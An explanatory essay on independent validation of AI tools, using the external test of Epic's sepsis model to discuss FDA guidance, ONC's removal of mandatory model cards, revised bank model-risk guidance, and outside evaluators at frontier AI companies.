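Hospitals could test Epic's sepsis model without Epic's help because they had stored its scores, they knew which patients had developed sepsis, and their researchers were free to publish the results. Most buyers of AI lack at least one of these advantages, and US rules now do less to make up for it. In 2026, federal agencies ended a requirement that health-software vendors disclose how they tested their prediction models, and replaced their guidance on validating bank models with a looser version.

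### How the sepsis model's weaknesses came to light

The University of Michigan's health system had licensed Epic's model and asked Karandeep Singh to chair a committee overseeing machine learning. Healthcare Innovation reports that this work made him curious about vendors who disclosed little about how well their tools performed.

To calculate an AUC, researchers need only the model's scores, the times it produced them and a record of which patients had the outcome. Michigan's records held all of this, so the team there could test Epic's model without seeing its code, asking Epic for data or letting Epic choose the patients.

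The University of Michigan team could also compare its AUC with the range in Epic's information sheet, and its result was much lower. If Epic had given customers no figure, the result would still have been disappointing, but hospitals could not have used it to judge how far to rely on the vendor's own testing.

Secrecy was a bigger obstacle to explaining the gap than to measuring it, because only Epic's customers can check its documentation to see how the company identified sepsis cases.

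Once the result was public, Epic had to respond with evidence. It cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that found an association between the system and a 4% reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis. Survival matters more to patients than an AUC does, but the association could have other causes, such as a general improvement in sepsis care. With both results public, hospitals could at least compare them.

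The main weakness of this arrangement was that nobody had a duty to run the test. Epic built the model on data from 2013 to 2015, and hundreds of hospitals were using it when the Michigan study appeared in June 2021. Such delays are common for clinical models. Singh called for more regulatory oversight and more open-source models, which hospitals could easily validate and switch off if they proved useless. He also thought Epic's models deserved extra scrutiny because Epic controls the platform on which hospitals run other developers' models, though he praised the company for allowing this.

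Researchers who depend on vendors for access may have to accept limits on what they publish. The comparison of seven eye-screening systems kept the companies anonymous, so a clinic could learn from it that some products were much worse than others, but not which ones to avoid.

### What the FDA asks of device makers

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that makers keep test data separate from development data, describe the sites that supplied the data, and plan how to monitor performance after sale. The appendices give an example of a model card (a short standard description of a model) and show how a maker could include one in a device's summary.

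Makers do not have to follow this advice. The FDA issued it as a draft, marked "Not for implementation", and even a final version would not be binding. An FDA agenda places the final version on its B-list, the lower of two priority levels. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027 include AI.

The FDA's final guidance on updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans in which a maker describes future changes to a model and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. For example, if the plan covers recalibration, the maker could correct a model that overestimates risk at new hospitals without waiting for another review.

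Public documents have often contained little evidence from multiple sites. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined 130 AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2020. The public summaries reported no evaluation at more than one site for 93 of the devices, and only retrospective evaluations for 126. The FDA may have seen tests that the summaries left out, so these figures reflect disclosure as well as testing. They also predate the current draft guidance.

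Some decision-support software is outside the FDA's jurisdiction. Mondaq's *Ringing In The New Year With Digital Health* lists four conditions for this exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices. It must work with medical information, support a health professional's decisions about care, and let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

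A doctor's review of the reasons for a prediction is a poor substitute for validation. A doctor who sees that a sepsis score rose because of a fast heartbeat and low blood pressure can judge whether the explanation makes sense for that patient, but she can't tell from it how often the model is right at her hospital.

In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its policy further, without first asking for public comment. It will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* predicts that more AI decision support will become available without FDA review.

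The FDA is still deciding how to regulate medical devices built on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. In August it published a discussion paper on them, which sets no requirements (FDA, 2026). According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper suggests a "competency assessment" loosely based on how doctors train, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical settings. Makers might also have to monitor the general-purpose model their product is built on, which another company may control and change.

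Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* adds that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. This would work only if someone records what happens to patients. Hospitals already record who develops sepsis, but the maker of a medical chatbot may see only the conversation, and so would not know whether a user with chest pain went to hospital or what the doctors found.

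### The end of mandatory model cards

A separate US agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies patient-record software. Hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments, so vendors have a strong reason to meet ONC's conditions.

From the start of 2025, those conditions included a model card for prediction tools, which the California Attorney General (2026) compared to a nutrition label. Vendors had to tell users how they had developed and tested each tool and how hospitals should use it. The card had fields for external validation, including the source of the outside data and who had run the test. Vendors did not have to run an external validation, but customers could see if there had been none.

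ONC abolished the requirement in a rule published on 28 October 2026 and effective 28 December. ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* presents the change as a way to reduce developers' costs and support innovation. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, the rule also removes vendors' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools and to submit plans for real-world testing of certified software.

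When ONC proposed the change in the Federal Register (2025), it said developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the cards. ONC knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had looked at a card, or that the cards had led anyone to remove a poor algorithm or test one on local data. It had earlier estimated that better information could save up to $3 billion over ten years by helping hospitals choose more sensitive sepsis models, but it now believed the expected benefits were not appearing.

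These are reasonable doubts about whether doctors use model cards at the bedside, but they are less relevant to whether the cards are useful to others. ONC made its proposal on 29 December 2025, about a year after vendors began to supply the cards. A hospital committee that read a card before buying a tool would have had little reason to publish that it had done so. The Michigan study shows another use for disclosure, since a small team compared a vendor's claim with the team's own data and informed hospitals across the country. Even so, ONC was right that disclosure alone may change little, because a hospital that learns its sepsis model is weak may have no convenient replacement that works with its record system.

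Developers also objected that other technology companies could sell similar tools without meeting these requirements. The complaint is fair, but extending the requirements to those companies would address it as well as ending them would. ONC acknowledged that it lacked the legal authority to treat similar technologies alike.

ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the whole proposal. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements as they were. According to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), hospitals and clinicians objected that the change would leave them to vet AI tools themselves. ONC dropped many of its other proposed cuts, removing 14 certification criteria instead of 34, but went ahead with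 the cut to the decision-support requirements. It has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts, and Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises them to review those contracts. A small rural hospital has less bargaining power than a large hospital group, so it may be less able to insist on seeing validation results. Information that a vendor supplies under a private contract may also be confidential, which would keep outside researchers from comparing it with independent results.

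Voluntary guidance addresses some of the same issues. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, published advice on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. They advise hospitals to ask vendors how they tested their tools, though this depends on vendors being willing to answer. They also advise hospitals to monitor the tools in use and report safety problems confidentially.

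### Independent validation in banks

Bank supervisors have treated independent validation as a normal part of using models since at least 2011, when US agencies issued guidance known as SR 11-7. The agencies wrote that the people who validate a model should generally not be the ones who build or use it, and should have no stake in the result.

On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced that guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced to national banks. The agencies also withdrew 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

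The new guidance keeps the principle of "effective challenge", which means that objective experts should examine a model critically at every stage from development to use. They need enough expertise to find problems, enough independence to remain objective and enough influence to get the problems fixed. But the agencies now write that the quality of a validation depends on its rigour and effectiveness, not on how the bank organises its risk management. A bank might therefore rely on a careful review by people close to the developers, as long as they remain objective.

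The agencies aim the guidance mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank just for failing to follow it, but they may act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They exclude generative AI and AI agents, which they consider too new and fast-changing, and leave each bank to decide how to control them.

Even in this weaker form, parts of the guidance would have helped hospitals. Banks generally validate a model before they first use it. If they urgently need it sooner, they should consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. They should also validate models they buy, even when the vendor withholds the code or data. A hospital that followed the same practice would have tested Epic's model on its own records before turning on the alerts.

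A bank has a strong reason to take such tests seriously because it loses money when its model underestimates the risk of default. A company that sells a model may lose customers if the model fails, but the direct harm falls on those customers or their patients. Rules that rely on this self-interest may therefore work less well for AI vendors than for banks.

Bank validation informs the bank's managers and supervisors, but other banks may never learn that a vendor's product failed. The Michigan team was independent of the developer and also published its results, so every other customer could benefit. The agencies base their guidance on supervisory experience and industry feedback, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of banks with and without independent validation would be.

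### Outside evaluators at frontier AI companies

Most arrangements for testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, are voluntary. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged to match this commitment at OpenAI, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month, six technology companies signed a legally non-binding White House accord that covers internal controls and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press.

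Some legislation goes further. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. California legislators drafted AB 1405 to regulate the auditors, who would have to enrol with a state agency. EU legislators postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Those duties depend on how an organisation uses AI, for example to select job applicants, and are separate from the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

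An evaluator inside an AI company could have much better access than the Michigan team had to Epic. The evaluator might examine a model before release, see how the company chose its tests and learn about unpublished results. But the Michigan researchers worked for one of Epic's customers and did not need Epic's permission to publish. An embedded evaluator has that freedom only if the agreement with the company guarantees it.

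Embedded evaluators also lack data on outcomes. An AI company can record what its model told a user, but the user's employer, doctor or bank is more likely to know whether the advice was any good. An evaluator who tested only the models would have missed the gap that Bean and colleagues found between language models and the people who used them. Embedded evaluators would therefore need to work with customers who can record outcomes.

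### Is independence worth the cost?

Clinical evidence is mixed on whether independent authors get different results. The difference was tiny for the risk models that Siontis and colleagues reviewed. It was larger for violence-risk tools, but hard to interpret.

There is better evidence that evaluators' choices affect results. The AUC of Epic's second sepsis model, for example, depended heavily on how researchers defined sepsis. An independent evaluator would offer little protection if it let the developer choose the definition after seeing the results. A developer could earn more trust by fixing the definition, the patients and the scoring method in advance and committing to publish the result whatever it is.

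Outsiders can measure a model's performance from its scores and the outcomes, but they may need more access to explain a failure. The training data, for example, could help them check for leakage, and they would need the exact version of the model to repeat a test. A sensible minimum for any high-stakes tool would be a stored record of every prediction, with its time and the model version, that the customer could link to outcomes and share with researchers.

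Hospitals have to protect patients' records and vendors want to protect their models, but a useful comparison doesn't require disclosing either. Each hospital can run the model on its own computers and publish only the number of patients, the number of cases and the results. Lyons's team compared nine hospitals using figures like these. This approach doesn't solve every problem for frontier models, because publishing a way to make a model help with an attack could cause harm. Clinical research offers little guidance here, because publishing a sepsis model's weaknesses doesn't create a similar risk.

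An evaluator who hopes for more work from a developer has a reason to be lenient. A study with financial ties to the developer can still produce an unflattering result. The Colorado study of Epic's sepsis model included an Epic employee among its researchers, and its result was less favourable than Epic's own figures. But we can't tell from one case how commercial auditors would behave if their income depended on keeping clients. To limit that pressure, the developer could pay into a fund, and a regulator or a group of customers could choose the evaluator.

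The harm from waiting for a test depends on how quickly people would otherwise discover a failure. Suppose that 80% of new warning tools each prevent two deaths a month across a hospital network, while the other 20% each cause one death a month. A test before release takes three months and always identifies the harmful tools.

| Policy | Expected deaths per tool |
|---|---|
| Test for three months before release | 0.8 × 3 × 2 = 4.8 |
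| Release at once, with harmful tools found after 24 months | 0.2 × 24 × 1 = 4.8 |
| Release at once, with harmful tools found after six months | 0.2 × 6 × 1 = 1.2 |

The first row shows deaths that a useful tool would have prevented during the wait, and the others show deaths that a harmful tool causes before hospitals withdraw it. With these invented numbers, testing first is no better than immediate release if failures take two years to discover, and clearly worse if good monitoring reveals them in six months. If a harmful tool stayed in use for five years, immediate release would cause 12 deaths per tool, and testing first would be much better.

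The FDA's idea of accepting more uncertainty before release is therefore reasonable only if monitoring is fast and reliable. Epic's first sepsis model is a poor precedent, because hospitals used it for years before most of them had any independent evidence. The idea also depends on hospitals being able to withdraw a harmful tool before it does much damage. Monitoring after release might come too late for an AI system that could cause a disaster in a single incident, and the record of clinical prediction models contains no comparable case.
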